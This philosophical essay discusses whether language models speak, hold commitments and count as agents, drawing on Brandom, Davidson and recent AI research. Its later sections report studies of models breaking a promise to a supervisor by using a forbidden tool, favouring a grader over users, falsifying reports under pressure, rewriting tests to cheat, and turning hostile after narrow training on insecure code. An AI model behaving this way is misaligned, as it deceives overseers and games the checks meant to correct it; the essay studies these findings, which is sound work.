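In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton starts by asking whether a model has said anything when it answers that the capital of France is Paris. The answer bears on agency because Davidson and Brandom both tie acting for reasons to meaning something by one's words.

The philosopher Ryan Simonelli has defended an inferentialist account on which a model that has only processed text can be sapient without being sentient. Such a model readily infers that a red tomato is coloured. If meaning consists entirely in what follows from what, it doesn't matter that the model has never seen a tomato. Brandom's example of a parrot shows the reverse case, since the parrot squawks "red" at red things but never concludes that they are coloured. Simonelli's account is close to the most extreme form of the inhumanists' separation of reason from the animal.

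Others who start from Brandom reach the opposite conclusion. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) holds that sophisticated behaviour alone can't make something a participant in giving and asking for reasons, because participants have commitments and entitlements, which current models lack. It suggests calling what models produce "degenerate speech acts".

On Brandom's account, Ana was committed to her claim about Spiderman partly because Ben held her to it. People routinely hold language models to their claims too. When a user points out that a program doesn't work, the model withdraws its claim that the program works, finds the fault and revises whatever depended on that claim. The user may also stop trusting what the model says. So if the model has no commitments, the reason must lie in how it treats corrections, because users already hold it to its claims.

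In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's sentences could have literal meanings only if the model had intentions of a certain kind, which it can't plausibly have. Hattiangadi also raised the serious dilemma for Brandom's hominids.

Another worry is that the model lacks the history that Davidson required of a thinker, since it has never encountered a squid or anything else it writes about. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, answer that human writing carries information about the world because the people who produce it see and handle things. A model trained on that writing is connected with squid through the people who encountered them, much as most of us are connected with quarks and ancient cities through what others tell us. They also require that training selected the model's inner state *because*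 it carries that information. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can only connect words with other words. Davidson could still say that people who learn about quarks from books first learned to talk about cups and dogs with a teacher who could see the same cups and dogs.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein break the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they represent the world internally and whether they have dispositions to act. Dispositions to act are much easier to investigate in agents that use tools than they were in chatbots. But better agents won't end the argument, because disputes about these systems grow out of deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, as Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

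### Agency as a licence

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject an assumption that all these arguments share, which is that a model either has what it takes to be an agent or doesn't. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular situations. They cite a study in which some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others didn't, though all had talked with the same kind of system. On this view it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming "more agentic", as if agency were a measurable quantity.

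Timaite and Castelle also worry that if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for harm that the company caused. They prefer to speak of the "social licensing" of agency, which raises the question of who grants the licence.

The word "licence" suggests a difficulty with their view. A driving licence is a social status, and nobody can discover it by examining a driver's brain. But the examiner awards it for an ability, which a person can have without the licence. Similarly, two users may disagree about whether a model is an agent, but if they disagree about whether it will find the fault in a program, one of them is wrong. Denying the solitary seabed machine the status of an agent, like denying something personhood in Wennemann's sense, doesn't settle what it can do.

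John Symons and Syed Abumusab focus more on what systems can do. According to Timaite and Castelle, they propose a minimal account of agency that doesn't presuppose an agent's own intentions or mental representations, and they hold that artificial agency has several context-dependent dimensions. They object that accounts modelled on adult human thinking risk excluding children. Timaite and Castelle criticize the proposal for still making agency a property of an individual, but that seems to be an advantage here. An investigator could examine a model's effect on a conversation separately from its ability to answer for what it did, and could rate it high on the first and low on the second.

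### The character in the story

Whether or not language models are agents, they behave much like people. Claude models have referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. One running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

Marks and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to an author. To predict how a story or an argument on a web forum continues, a model has to keep track of what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

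Their best evidence comes from training on a narrow task that changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when users had asked only for ordinary programs. The model began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who would secretly sabotage a customer's program is more likely to have other bad intentions, even though nothing about faulty code itself implies a wish like this. The same training did not have this effect when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for flawed code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

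Some of the resemblance to humans is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be warm in conversation. But no developer would have asked Claude to say that it would be wearing a blazer.

Marks and colleagues also consider behaviour that no human character would show. Models that can solve advanced mathematics problems have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this kind of mixture of superhuman ability and errors that few people would make "strange intelligence". Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a humanlike character but lacks the skill, like a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water. This may explain the miscounted letters, but it is too convenient as a general policy, because any inhuman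 behaviour could count as a failed attempt at human behaviour. Still, uneven abilities don't make an agent significantly nonhuman in kind, since the gravel collector could be very bad at spelling and still give reasons for collecting gravel.

It is harder to tell whether anything besides the character has goals. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster in a friendly mask, which plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. Others compare it to an operating system that runs a simulation and has no more purpose than the laws of physics. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that fits neither picture neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as if by a user, that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. For heads, the task was to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and for tails, it was to write a program to poison a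 city's water. The message ended just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

The Assistant's preferences affected words that weren't the Assistant's. The network may have preferences of its own, or the character's preferences may have influenced the rest of the story. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

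If the agent is only the character, its agency is humanlike because the character was modeled on humans. This is weak support for the bounded view. A portrait of a man looks like a man because a man sat for it, which doesn't show that paint can represent nothing else. Marks and colleagues point out that systems such as those that learned chess and Go from scratch must have a kind of agency that does not come from human characters. They add that personas might explain less about an AI trained for very unfamiliar work, such as running machinery in hundreds of scattered factories, and the seabed machine is close to this case.

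### Copies and conventions

Human characters provide little guidance for some parts of a model's situation. Marks and colleagues mention working with many copies of oneself and having no lasting memory. A developer can run one model in thousands of conversations at once, and nothing carries over from one conversation to another unless somebody stores it.

When a model runs as many copies, it can be hard to keep track of who is committed to what. Suppose that on Monday a shop's AI agent promises a customer a refund, and on Tuesday another copy, with no record of the conversation, refuses it. The customer might hold the second copy to the promise because it is the same model. She might think that only Monday's copy made the promise, and that it no longer exists. Most likely she will hold the shop to it, as she would if two human clerks had contradicted each other. But the clerks have separate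 lives and reputations, whereas the copies differ only in what they have read. Brandom's theory can handle the case once someone decides which thing is the speaker, a decision people rarely have to make about one another.

Copies also complicate the social condition. Two copies that check each other's work may be companions, like two of the mines, or parts of one system, like two crawlers. They can disagree because their notes may differ, but they are likely to share blind spots.

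Groups of models can arrive at conventions that nobody gave them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put between 24 and 200 agents in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a shared list, and both gained if their choices matched and lost if they didn't. The agents had a record of only a few of their own recent encounters and weren't told that they belonged to a group. Even so, whole groups settled on a single name. Groups could strongly favour one name even when agents tested alone showed no such bias, and a minority committed to a different name could move the group to it.

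This experiment is a working example of Heath's circle of matching expectations. It shows that a convention can spread through a population with no central control and no living members. But it doesn't show that the agents treated a mismatched name as *incorrect*, because they lost points for mismatches, and agents that only tracked their points would have converged too. The agents had also learned from human writing, which is full of conventions, so the experiment can't show how conventions arise among agents that have never encountered them.

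### Keeping a promise or pleasing a grader

It is hard to tell whether an agent follows a norm or only tracks its points, for the same reason it was hard to identify the ticket-taker's rule. During post-training, an automatic grader scores what the model does, and the developers try to make the grader reward what they want. As long as they succeed, a model that cares about doing the job properly will behave identically to one that cares about its score.

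In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so they changed that belief and measured how the behaviour changed.

To give the model a belief about what the grader likes, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that took the belief for granted. Telling the model directly doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. The documents described only what somebody preferred, not how any AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

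Changing one belief isn't enough. In the programming language Python, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, and the program runs the same either way. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers double marks, and starts to use them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double marks too. So the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and taught another copy the reverse. The measure is:

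grader gap = (rate of double marks when only the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when only users prefer them)

A model that serves its users will have a negative gap, and a reward-seeking model will have a positive one.

The researchers used three such matters of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They tested four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a long course of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of style, pair of parties and direction. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the trend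 was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

Using double quotation marks isn't a moral duty, so the researchers repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

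| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the job done. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

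To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one known party and tried to identify that party. They usually succeeded, though a model trained to please users often still favoured the grader. They also tested a model that another group had trained on coding problems until it cheated by rewriting the tests. Its average gap on one matter of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second cheating model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

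The evidence on o3 comes from a single course of training and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than the original had before training on any documents, perhaps because honesty came up so often in them. But such an effect can't easily explain why two copies of the late version, trained on matching documents, ended up 78 points apart.

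It isn't clear that the late version has a language but no norms, which would make it a counterexample to the normative condition. In one of its private reasoning traces, the model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Then it used the tool. A system that can classify what it is about to do as a broken promise has some grasp of the norm it is breaking, and Wennemann's swindler was a person because he *could* have given an honest reason. Pleasing the grader may also be a kind of norm, just as a clerk who obeys his manager and ignores the customers still has standards, though poor ones. The experiment shows whose preferences the model follows when they conflict, but not yet whether it regards any of them as correct.

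### Telling the two apart

An agent that follows a norm can think that an authority is wrong about what the norm requires. Suppose researchers used the same kind of documents to convince a model that its grader accepts only 5 as the sum of 68 and 57. A model that only sought reward would answer 5, while one that was adding would answer 125 and might point out that the grader was faulty. The researchers could extend the test beyond arithmetic by using promises, and see whether the model ever defended keeping a promise when the grader punished it for doing so.

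What causes a change in the model's behaviour also matters. The researchers could give one copy a good argument that a rule is mistaken while the grader continues to reward the rule. They could tell a second copy, without any argument, that the grader has dropped the rule. If only the argument changed the model's behaviour, that would be evidence of answerability. If only the announcement did, the model would be following the score and ignoring reasons. The researchers could also test how far a correction spreads, including whether the model revises related claims that no grader would ever check.

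Removing the grader is the most direct test and the hardest to carry out. A model that keeps promises because they are promises should still keep them when it believes nobody will ever score it. But models look for signs of a grader even where there are none. Højmark and colleagues quote one that chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought the *real* graders would reward this. Behaviour alone can't identify a model that reasons this way about every test, so researchers would have to look inside it, as they did with the Sokoban network's plans. Højmark and colleagues cite an early example from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed what it did and lowered its score in training.

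Without a comparable figure for humans, none of these results could show that a model is *less* answerable than people are. People break promises for money, and many are more honest when someone is watching. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for an ordinary employee choosing between a promise and a bonus, because no one can raise two copies of her to believe opposite things about the boss.
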